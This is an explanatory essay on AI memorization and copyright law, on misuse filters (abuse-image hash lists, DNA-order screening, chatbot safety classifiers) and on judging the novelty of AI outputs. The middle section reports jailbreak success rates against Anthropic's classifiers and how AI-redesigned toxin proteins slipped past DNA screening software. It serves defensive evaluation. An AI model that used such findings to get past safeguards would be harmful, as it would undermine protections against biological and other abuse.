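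The publishers reply that a product can compete with their work without quoting it. PPC Land reports their calculation that generating a million 500-word news-style articles would cost about $6,800. If the law recognises this kind of harm, showing that copying is rare doesn't answer the complaint. OpenAI says the law doesn't recognise it, because copyright doesn't protect authors from competition by new works that take none of their expression.

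Microsoft argues that memorization does not affect whether training on books is fair use. It relies on *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 California decision in which the judge assumed that memorization had occurred and still found that training had a very different purpose from the books. By 11 November 2026, when Hendrix reported on Microsoft's case, Stein had accepted 56 briefs from outside groups and individuals but had not yet decided the motions for summary judgment.

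A German court has given memorization much more weight. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a music rights society sued over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT returned in response to simple requests. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that the lyrics memorized in the model were themselves reproductions under copyright law, and that the outputs also infringed copyright. It also held that the exception for text and data mining, which allows some copying for automated analysis, did not cover this memorization. The judgment was open to appeal.

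The court could infer memorization because lyrics that long and distinctive would not appear by chance. On this reasoning, one successful extraction may be enough for a claim about one song, however rarely users ask for it. The rate per million conversations would matter more to the size of the harm than to whether the model contains a copy. The society's July 2026 case against the music generator Suno concerned recognisable melodies, which a count of words cannot detect.

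Mark Lemley, a law professor, and A. Feder Cooper, a computer scientist, propose, as a middle position, that a model should count as a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract from it. Under this test, Llama 3.1 70B would probably count as a copy of the first *Harry Potter* novel, because it reproduced nearly all of the book from the opening words. It would not count as a copy of *Sandman Slim*, although Meta trained it on both books.

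It is hard to decide what counts as easy, because many cases lie between getting a song with a plain request, which is surely easy, and getting a few dozen words after millions of attempts, which surely is not. Extraction probabilities could make the test more exact, but a court would still have to choose the threshold. It would also have to decide whether to test the bare model or the product with its filters, because a filter can make a passage hard to obtain without removing it from the model.

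### Measuring copied plots and characters

*CopyBench* (2024), by Tong Chen, Akari Asai and colleagues, tests language models on copyrighted fiction, including for copying that word counts miss. One part looks for literal copying, as an extraction test does. In another, the model receives the beginning of an existing story and has to write an original one. Automatic checks then look for events and characters from the existing story in what the model wrote.

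Literal copying rose faster than non-literal copying as models grew. Between the versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, literal copying increased from 0.2% to 10.5% of cases, while non-literal copying more than doubled from 2.3%. For the smaller model, a test that looked only for shared wording would have missed most of the copying. Chen and colleagues also found that methods meant to prevent copying as a model writes reduced mainly the literal kind, and that some training meant to improve a model's behaviour could increase non-literal copying.

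This supports the paper's point that an output can reproduce a work's expression without its wording. Such a test might detect this in GPT-4.1's continuation of *A Game of Thrones*, which scored zero for near-verbatim recall.

The scores still fall short of a legal finding. A shared event may be a stock scene, such as a funeral or a quarrel between brothers, and a shared character may be only a name. A score that treated three common events as worse than one highly original event would have the same weakness as a word count. The automatic judge can also be wrong about whether two events are the same, and readers can disagree. A test like *CopyBench* is therefore better suited to comparing models, or to finding outputs that a lawyer should read alongside the original, than to deciding whether a particular story infringes.

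## Can misuse filters catch harmful material that is on no list?

A misuse filter has to decide at once, when a user uploads a picture, a laboratory orders DNA or a chatbot is about to answer. Some filters check the item against a list of things people have already judged harmful. Others analyze the item itself, so they can catch harmful material that is on no list, but they are also more likely to flag something harmless by mistake.

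### Hash lists for abuse images

The best-established misuse filters look for images of child sexual abuse. Specialist organisations confirm that a picture is illegal and put its hash, a short digital fingerprint, on a list. Platforms calculate the hash of each uploaded picture and compare it with the list. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation, assesses such material and keeps one of the lists. Its technology chief, Sexton (2026), describes the comparison in *Separating fact from fiction* as checking whether a number is in a database. With perceptual hashes, platforms can also find slightly altered copies.

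False alarms seem to be rare, though estimates differ. Hany Farid, a computer scientist who helped develop the hashing system PhotoDNA, told the US Congress in 2019 that the system's expected error rate was about one in 50 billion. Ofcom calls the risk of error in perceptual hashing non-negligible. If Farid's figure is the chance that two unrelated pictures match, a platform that compares every upload with a million hashes would wrongly flag about one upload in 50,000.

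Someone also has to maintain a list for each kind of harm. In 2022 Ofcom knew of several shared databases for child abuse images, one for terrorism and one for intimate images posted without consent, but none for fraudulent advertisements.

A newly generated image is on no list. Even a new picture of a victim whose other images are listed will normally not match, because a perceptual hash compares whole pictures and doesn't recognise people. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* counts 4,586 AI-generated images in 2025, about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that IWF recorded that year. Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that IWF found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, about 40% more than in all of 2025. AI-generated videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025, according to IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026).

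The number of images apparently fell by about a third in 2025 before rising again. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) counts 8,029 images and videos for 2025, up 14% on the year before, which implies a total of about 7,000 in 2024, nearly all of them images. Sexton says that IWF's figures reflect how much its analysts can assess, not the amount in circulation.

Once analysts have assessed a new image, the list works as well for it as for any other. British law treats realistic AI-generated images like photographs, and IWF adds their hashes to the same list. The weakness is the delay before an image is assessed. The Report Remove service shortens this delay by letting children report sexual images of themselves so that platforms can block the images. According to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, the service received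 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those fakes may come from ordinary photo editing, and children can only report images they know about.

### Classifiers for unlisted images

A platform needs a classifier to find abuse images before anyone has reported them. Developers train the classifier on confirmed abuse images and harmless ones, and the platform sends pictures that score above a threshold to a human reviewer. Because the classifier scores a picture by what it shows, it can in principle find new photographs as well as AI-generated images.

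Looking for signs that an image was made by AI would be a poor substitute. The IWF's analysts used to recognise many AI-generated images by their style, but found in 2025 that this no longer worked. Whether a realistic image is illegal in Britain also doesn't depend on how it was made.

Published error rates for these classifiers are scarce and easy to misread. The European Commission's 2022 impact assessment for a proposed law on child abuse material quoted figures for a classifier from Thorn, an American nonprofit. At one setting, 99.9% of the images it flagged were abuse images, and it found 80% of the abuse images in the test data. The 99.9% figure is a precision, so it depends on how common abuse images were in that data.

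If half of the test images were abusive, the classifier would have flagged about 0.08% of the harmless ones. On a platform where one upload in 100,000 is abusive, 100 million uploads would contain 1,000 abuse images. At the same error rates, the classifier would find 800 of them and wrongly flag about 80,000 other pictures, so only about 1% of its flags would be correct. The real proportions may be better or worse. Even on the pessimistic reading of Farid's figure, the rate of false matches is one in 50,000 uploads, about 40 times lower than the classifier's false positive rate.

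### Checking DNA orders against a database

Laboratories that need a gene usually order it from a company that manufactures DNA. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, these companies use screening software to compare each order with sequences linked to toxins or pathogens. Government lists of dangerous agents don't include the sequences, so an industry consortium built a shared database. In 2025 it set up a separate body to work out which sequences the software should catch.

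Screening software usually compares an ordered sequence with known sequences and flags the order only if the best match is a listed one (Abel, Alexanian and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond sequence similarity*). This can produce false alarms because a regulated organism also has many harmless genes. It can also miss a protein that does the same damage as a listed one but has a different sequence.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested how serious the second problem was. They used AI to redesign proteins of concern on a computer and ran the results through screening software. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports roughly 76,000 variants of 72 proteins. The software caught nearly all the original proteins but missed many variants.

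Two of the four tools did fairly well, one had mixed results and one let most of the variants through, according to an account quoted in Schneier on Security's *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race*. The developers of three of the tools then updated them. Ticong (2025), in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, gives a detection rate of about 23% for one tool before the updates and an average of 72% afterwards. Because the first figure covers only one tool, the difference between the two doesn't measure the improvement.

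The updated tools did better on the variants that matter most, those that computer models judged more likely to keep the original protein's function. An earlier version of the study, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, reports that the tools detected an average of 97% of these. Science News says the updated software missed about 3% of variants, which is presumably the same result. Among all variants, the tools still missed an average of about 28%. Many of these were probably harmless, since the software generally did not flag designs unlikely to fold into a shape like the original's.

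All of these results rest on predicted function. Wittmann and colleagues did not make any of the proteins, so they could not tell how many would have worked. The models might have rated a useless design highly or a dangerous one poorly. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues later took harmless proteins through the whole process in a laboratory. Their results suggest that the design tools tested may not yet be able to change a protein enough to evade updated software while keeping it functional, though design tools are improving.

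### Short fragments

Short fragments of a sequence contain less information, so Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested whether the updated software could still recognise them. They used a score called the Matthews correlation coefficient, which counts both kinds of error:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

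TP and TN are the numbers of harmful and harmless items the tool classified correctly. FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of harmful items it missed. A perfect tool scores 1, and guessing scores about 0. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless items, a tool that classified 90 of each correctly would score 0.8, and one that classified 75 of each correctly would score 0.5.

The four tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8 on short fragments. Two did about as well on fragments as on whole sequences. The third missed many harmful fragments, and the fourth raised too many false alarms at every length. Newer versions of the third and fourth tools did better. Wittmann and colleagues conclude that updated tools work against the AI design methods now in wide use, but would fail if AI could design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones.

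### Screening for what a protein does

Abel and colleagues propose adding a check of what the protein would do. Software would predict properties like the protein's shape and what it binds to, and flag the order if these suggested a harmful function. They argue that this is feasible because only a tiny fraction of possible proteins help or harm an organism. Those that do must meet physical and chemical requirements, which leave patterns a model can learn.

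A filter only has to determine whether it can confidently rule out one particular harmful function, not everything a protein does. Abel and colleagues suggest training a small model for each function on proteins that have it and proteins that don't. Each model would classify the function as ruled out, likely or uncertain, and experts would review the order in the last two cases. Abel and colleagues would begin with toxins, because biologists understand comparatively well how a toxin's structure produces its effect.

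Abel and colleagues acknowledge that errors may add up as the number of models grows. If 50 models each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless orders, and their mistakes were independent, together they would flag about 39% of harmless orders (1 − 0.99^50). Abel and colleagues therefore also suggest combining models that predict different properties into a single profile of a protein.

Most measurements of protein function come from natural proteins or close relatives of them, so a model may be least reliable on the unfamiliar designs it is supposed to catch. Researchers also have to agree on which functions are dangerous enough to flag. Wittmann and colleagues think the sequence alone may not be enough for short fragments, and that software may also have to consider the customer and other orders. In July 2026 they wrote that no screen based on predicted function was ready for use.

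*Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* (2026) finds that the guidance and legislation on screening DNA orders put forward by Britain, the United States, New Zealand and the European Union still centre on databases of known pathogens. The American framework of 2024 sets a minimum length of sequence that software should recognise, and recommends a much shorter one from October 2026. The shorter length makes the comparison more sensitive but doesn't change what the software compares. Better software also doesn't help when a manufacturer doesn't screen at all, as Ticong says some do not.

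### Banned words and written policies in chatbots

The simplest filter for a chatbot is a list of banned terms. It takes little compute, and anyone can see why it blocked a message. But a list that includes "nerve agent" would block a student's question about the history of chemical disarmament, and would pass a dangerous request that contained none of the listed terms. The DNA filter likewise flags harmless genes from regulated organisms.

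Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, showed how often a word list can be wrong. They studied a training corpus whose developers had removed every web page containing a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31% fell into groups with mainly sexual content. Other groups covered subjects such as science and medicine. A chatbot filter using the same list would presumably refuse many harmless questions about them.

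Anthropic uses classifiers trained on a written policy instead. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how the company builds them:

1. People write a policy that names forbidden and permitted subjects, such as making chemical weapons and ordinary chemistry.
2. A language model writes many example conversations on both sides of the line, in different styles and languages.
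3. The developers train one classifier to check what the user writes and another to check the answer.
4. The second classifier updates its score as the answer appears, so it can stop the chatbot partway through.

If the policy changes, the developers can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without waiting for people to send enough real requests of the new kind.

In a test with 10,000 computer-generated attempts to get forbidden information, 86% succeeded against a Claude model without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised the share of refused requests in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. An earlier prototype had withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts by outside testers, but refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

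The 4.4% came from Anthropic's own test set, and people who keep trying may do better than a fixed set of prompts. In February 2025, the company invited the public to try to get forbidden answers to questions at eight levels. Four of the 339 participants passed all eight.

The next version refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). If nearly all of that traffic is harmless, 10 million requests would lead to about 5,000 wrongful refusals, compared with some 38,000 at the earlier rate. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system and found one serious weakness. Two changes account for much of the improvement. The classifier now reads the question and the answer together, because an answer that looks harmless alone may be harmful in context. The system also runs a first check on every exchange and passes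 only suspicious ones to a second check that uses more compute.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes the policy as input each time it makes a decision, so an operator can change the rules without any retraining. OpenAI notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate, and that gpt-oss-safeguard is slower and needs more computing power.

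These results strongly support using classifiers instead of word lists in chatbots, where users can phrase the same request in many ways. They don't show that a classifier will catch a kind of harm that nobody thought of when writing the policy. A policy is also a list, but it lists subjects instead of words, and each entry covers far more cases.

### Using both kinds of filter

Sexton compares the tools used against abuse imagery to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that other slices can cover. Suppose 60% of the abuse images uploaded to a platform are already listed. If the list finds all of those and a classifier finds 80% of the rest, together they would find 92%.

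Combining safeguards helps only if they miss different things. In the DNA study, all four tools were less likely to flag variants whose structure was further from the original's, both before and after the updates. Running an order through two of them would therefore help less than their separate detection rates suggest. Checking the customer is a more independent safeguard, as *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains, because the risk also depends on who is ordering a sequence and why. If a dangerous design looks unlike anything in the database, a customer check might still catch the order, for example because the customer has no laboratory.

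False alarms also accumulate, so it makes sense to treat a match with a listed image differently from a classifier's flag. A platform can reasonably block an upload that matches a confirmed abuse image, while allowing appeals in case of mistakes. A classifier's flag is better treated as a reason for a person to review the image. If the reviewer confirms that the image is illegal, its hash can go on the list, and other platforms can then block copies without reviewing the image again.

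False positives can have severe consequences. In 2022 Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times that Google's detection system had flagged photographs a father took of his son for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore his account. Sexton agrees that companies need human oversight and a working way to correct false positives.

Review also takes time and money. At the error rates in the earlier example, reviewers would look at about 80,800 pictures to confirm 800. The base rate is even lower for DNA companies. James Diggans of the manufacturer Twist Bioscience told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to have malicious proteins made, so nearly every order the software flags must be innocent. Expert review is practical there because a company handles far fewer orders than a social network handles pictures, and a customer can wait a day for DNA. A chatbot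 user expects an answer in seconds, so there is usually no time for a person to check the classifier's decision.

Lists can protect privacy better than classifiers, an advantage that detection rates don't measure. A lookup can compare fingerprints without any person or model examining the item's contents. A classifier has to process the picture, sequence or conversation itself, and a human reviewer may then have to see it too. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* presents a service that uses private lookups to screen DNA orders, which often contain trade secrets. The paper predicts that advances in protein design will gradually make such screening less effective.

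The law may permit neither method for private messages. Sexton complained in June 2026 that companies in the European Union lacked a clear legal framework for voluntarily searching these messages for abuse material, even with hash lists.

DNA filters, like hash lists, are hard for outsiders to check. Wittmann and colleagues keep their sequences under controlled access because the data could help someone do harm. Abel and colleagues would restrict the most sensitive function-predicting models in the same way and let most manufacturers use them only as an online service. A manufacturer could then screen its orders without seeing the dangerous examples, but it would have to trust the model's developers about how many dangerous sequences the model misses.

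## Does the absence of a match show that an output is new?

A DNA screen that finds no match shows only that the ordered sequence resembles nothing on the screen's list. People who judge originality often go further and treat an empty search as evidence that an AI system has produced something new. A single match can disprove a claim of originality, but an empty search can only support it, and how strongly depends on how likely the search was to find a source if one existed.

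### Wording that appears nowhere else

Merrill and colleagues built a search tool called Rusty-DAWG to measure how much of a model's wording is new. It measures a text's n-novelty, which is the share of its n-grams that do not occur in the training data. It also finds the longest matching suffix at each position, which is the longest run of tokens that ends there and occurs in the training data.

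Their example uses letters instead of words. The training data consists of "hello" and "world", and the model writes "lloyd".

| Letter | l | l | o | y | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest matching suffix | l | ll | llo | none | d |
| Length | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

One of the five letters is new (y), as are two of the four pairs (oy and yd), two of the three triples, and both runs of four. The share of the text that counts as new therefore ranges from 20% to 100%, depending on n.

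In the 2024 study's sample of later human writing, 5% of the 2-grams and 98% of the 10-grams were new, compared with 8% and 93% in text by Pythia-12B. The longest match was 66 tokens in the human sample and 376 in the model's text. The model combined words at least as freely as people do over short stretches, but it repeated long passages more often.

These rates change with the settings. When the model always chose the most probable token, only 69% of its 10-grams were new. The comparison with human writing also depends on which human text is used. The model's text looked original when Merrill and colleagues compared it with documents that the developers had kept out of training, but a quarter of those documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training data, which suggests that the corpus contained copies of them.

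### Rebuilding a text from web pages

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, turned this kind of search into a score called the Creativity Index. It measures how much of a text someone could put together from pieces of existing web pages. For a minimum length L, a program finds every run of L or more words that also occurs in the reference set. The share of the text's words that lie outside all of these runs is uniq(L), and the index adds up these shares over a range of lengths:

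Creativity Index = Σ uniq(L)

Suppose the first six words of a ten-word text occur together on a web page, and no other run of five or more words has a match. For L = 5 and L = 6, four of the ten words are unique, so uniq(L) is 0.4. For L = 7 and above, all ten are unique, so uniq(L) is 1. Summed over lengths 5 to 8, the index is 0.4 + 0.4 + 1 + 1 = 2.8, out of a possible 4.

The search is fast because if a run of words occurs on the web, the same run without its first word does too. The program can therefore move through the text without going back, and it needs at most two lookups per word. It can also count close paraphrases as matches by comparing the text's word embeddings with those of the web pages that BM25 ranks as most similar.

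Professional writers and historical figures scored 66.2% higher on average than models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2 Chat when the texts were checked against 900 million web pages. For novels, the gap was 52% when only exact matches counted and 102% when paraphrases also counted, so some of the models' apparently new wording was close to existing text. The difference was consistent enough for Lu and colleagues to detect machine-written text by its low score, more accurately than DetectGPT did. A lookup can help show that a machine wrote a text, but the evidence is only statistical.

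The index depends heavily on the reference set. A published story by Hemingway would score zero if the search found the story itself, so Lu and colleagues first removed documents that copied or quoted it. GPT-4 had trained on newer and private text that the reference set lacked, so passages it borrowed could have been counted as original. For GPT-4, they searched text written by other language models instead.

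### New phrases and creative ones

Unmatched wording can also be nonsense. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to read passages of New Yorker fiction and AI-written passages based on summaries of them. A short expression counted as creative only if the writers judged that it made sense alone, made sense in context, and was unusual or surprising. Most of the AI passages came from OLMo and OLMo 2, two models with public training data, so the researchers could measure n-gram novelty properly.

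The study collected 8,618 judgments. The quarter of expressions with the highest n-gram novelty consisted mostly of expressions that the writers did not find creative (about 91%). That figure is high partly because creative expressions were rare. The writers rated only about 7% of expressions as novel, and if 7% of all expressions are creative, even a perfect ranking would leave 72% of its top quarter uncreative. N-gram novelty still carried some information, since an increase of one standard deviation roughly doubled the odds that a writer found an expression creative.

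The more informative errors are in the other direction, where a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average n-gram novelty. One was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which uses ordinary words but struck a writer as a creative way to show a couple's emotional distance. GPT-5's phrase "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" has rare wording but did not fit its passage. In the OLMo models' text, expressions with rarer wording tended to make less sense in context, but human writing did not show this pattern.

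The odds of producing a creative expression were about half as high for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as for people. That result comes from five passages per model, and newer models have replaced both.

This shows that developers could raise a model's n-gram novelty without making its writing more original in a way readers care about. It doesn't show that the unmatched phrases were old, because creativity is a stricter standard than newness.

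### Borrowed ideas in AI-written research

A research idea can be old even if every sentence that describes it is new. Copyright doesn't protect such ideas under its substantial similarity test, but researchers expect credit for them. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for uncredited sources of the ideas in 50 AI-written research documents. Thirty-six were proposals on language processing, written for the study with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other 14 were examples that two earlier projects had published to show what AI could do.

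The experts scored each document from 1 (completely novel) to 5 (a one-to-one match with the method of one or two earlier papers). A 4 meant that a significant part of the method combined two or three earlier works. Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism. They told the experts to presume that the documents rephrased existing research and to look for the originals. They also told the experts the study's hypothesis, that AI proposals contain significant plagiarism, and asked them to support it by concentrating on strong cases.

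Such instructions can lead experts to exaggerate, so Gupta and Pruthi emailed the supposed sources' authors about every score of 4 or 5 and adjusted the scores based on the replies. The source authors confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents. Including six more cases whose source authors could not be reached would bring the total to 36%. Judging from the published scores, another six documents dropped below 4 after the source authors replied, so they upheld about two thirds of the accusations they answered. The experts' suspicion did produce false alarms, and the emails caught at least some of them. But the source authors are not neutral, since they gain credit if a case is confirmed.

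Even a random sample of 50 documents would leave a plausible range of 14% to 37% for the true rate, and these documents were not chosen at random. Each expert received five new proposals and chose three to examine, perhaps those that looked familiar. By the published counts, seven of the 36 new proposals examined were confirmed cases, or 19%. If the 24 that nobody chose contained no plagiarism, the rate across all 60 would be 12%. The true rate could also be higher, because the experts had limited time and may have missed sources. Nobody examined human proposals under the same instructions, so the study can't show that AI borrows more than people do.

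It does show that how reviewers approach a document affects what they find. In one of the two earlier projects, experts had rated AI proposals as more novel than human ones. Of the four proposals that project published, Gupta and Pruthi's experts gave one a 5 and another a 4, and the source authors confirmed both. The proposal that received a 5 describes a "resonance graph" that corresponds to the weighted adjacency matrix in an existing paper. A reviewer judging whether an idea seems new may never look for that paper.

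Automatic checks did not find it either. The system that wrote the proposals had compared each one with the ten most similar papers it found in an academic database, but this removed only about 1% of the proposals. To test detectors directly, Gupta and Pruthi created 480 proposals, each deliberately based on one known paper.

| Detector | Plagiarised proposals detected |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given the source paper | 89.0% |
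| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the source paper | 88.8% |
| GPT-4o, searching for the source | 68.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, searching for the source | 51.3% |
| OpenScholar, an academic search system (36 proposals) | 0% |
| Turnitin (36 proposals) | 0% |

The models usually recognised the borrowing when they had the source, so finding the source was the harder part. But the test contained no original proposals, so a detector that called everything plagiarised would have scored 100%, and the results don't show how often these detectors would wrongly flag original work. Search has also improved since, as the best PAN 2026 system showed, although in that task the sources were always in the collection.

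### Solved problems on the open list

It is easier to tell whether a result is old in mathematics, because two papers often prove exactly the same statement. Much of the evidence concerns the more than a thousand problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom's online list of these problems marked 685 of 1,105 as open at the end of October 2025. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain that this label is unreliable because the problems and their solutions are scattered across many publications. They used GPT-5 to find published solutions to ten problems that the list had not marked as solved.

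An AI system can also solve such a problem without anyone noticing that it is old. In January 2026, AI produced a proof for Erdős Problem 397. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the problem turned out to have been on a 2012 selection test for China's International Mathematical Olympiad team. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind study of 700 Erdős problems counted 13 as dealt with, five by seemingly new solutions and eight because a solution was already in the literature.

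*From Solvers to Research* also counts the entries in a public record of AI work on Erdős problems, using data through June 2026. By the lower of its two counts, AI had produced 57 results with little human help for which nobody had found comparable literature. For another 24, someone found comparable literature later. So people later found comparable literature for about 30% of the results that had no known match at first, and that share can still rise as they keep looking.

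*Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) describes an AI search for open problems in functional analysis, a branch of mathematics that studies infinite-dimensional spaces. The search produced about 126 apparent full solutions. The literature had already answered about 140 other problems and implied the answers to roughly 115 more. The paper calls its claims of novelty provisional, because an earlier proof may use different terminology or follow from a more general theorem. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists 50 open problems as resolved with AI, 14 of them related to Erdős, but presents the list as evidence of what people claim, not as a count of what AI has newly solved.

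How much an empty search proves can be calculated. Let q be the share of supposedly open problems that already have a published solution, and r the search's recall, the chance that it finds a solution that exists. After an empty search, the chance that the result is old is

q(1 − r) / (q(1 − r) + 1 − q)

If q is 60%, close to the eight in 13 in the DeepMind study, and r is 80%, a search that finds no match still leaves a 23% chance that the result is old. If q is only 1%, that chance falls to 0.2%. Nobody knows r for a literature search, and it is probably lowest for solutions in obscure places.

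### Checking a proof and checking its originality

A proof can be correct whether or not it is new, and a computer can check its correctness without consulting any source. The program Lean, for example, checks every step of a formally written proof against the rules of logic. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) discusses two AI proofs of a famous conjecture about the difficulty of algebraic computations, which Anthropic and OpenAI released on the same day. He writes that their Lean versions certify correctness well beyond what a journal would normally demand. At first look, the two proofs seemed to use similar techniques. A search that evening would have matched OpenAI's proof with Anthropic's earlier one, but the match could not have shown whether one drew on the other.

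*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) records how people checked one result for correctness and originality. The problem asks how far a + b can exceed n while a! b! still divides n! (a + b − n)!. On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a proof by two AI systems, GPT-5.2 Pro and the Lean-based Aristotle. The wording on Bloom's website was vague, and users of its forum decided that the proof settled only part of what Erdős had meant. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a given statement, but people have to decide whether that statement is the right one. Two days later the systems produced a proof of the intended version.

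A forum user called KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, then searched for one and found none. That record makes the empty result better evidence that the AI's solution is new than a quick search by a stranger would be. But Sothanaphan points out that nobody can prove that no earlier solution exists.

On 11 January the mathematician Carl Pomerance, replying to questions from the forum, wrote that a similar result should follow from modifying an argument in a 2015 paper of his, using a lemma identical to one in the AI proof. He then wrote up the extension and got a slightly stronger result. The AI systems had apparently solved an open problem, but with a method close to one already in print. A search for the theorem would not reveal this similarity, because the 2015 paper does not contain the theorem.

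Timothy Gowers, another mathematician, suggests a measure that might capture the difference. His *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) responds to an AI disproof of Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He proposes to measure a proof's complexity by how long a hint an expert would need to find it. A routine variation on a known method would need only a short hint. The idea needs refining, because an expert could try every possible short hint, and Gowers leaves those details open. It would also measure how far a proof is from what experts can do, which is not quite the same as whether anyone has published it.

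### An algorithm that experts had sought for decades

Claims of originality are much stronger for famous problems. One such problem is finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. In *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song gave a method that does this without random choices, in time proportional to the size of the network. Earlier methods either used randomness or were very slightly slower. Aaronson quotes the three researchers as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They then checked the proof themselves, simplified it and made it clearer.

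Researchers had wanted such an algorithm for decades, and Aaronson's wife Dana spent about two years on the problem. They would almost certainly have noticed a published solution, so q was tiny before anyone searched. Later work also supports the claim. *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Bosagh Zadeh, 2026) reviews the earlier results and credits the three with proving that the number of comparisons between links need only grow in proportion to the number of links. Another researcher soon put the number at no more than 944 per link, and Bosagh Zadeh lowered that limit to less than six, partly by adapting the new method.

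The result is new, but not every part of it is. Bosagh Zadeh notes that the step from few comparisons to a fast algorithm uses an earlier theorem by Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran. The claim that AI supplied the main ideas is a separate one about how the work was done, so neither a proof checker nor a literature search can test it. For now it rests on the word of the three researchers, and their saved exchanges with the model would be the natural evidence to examine.
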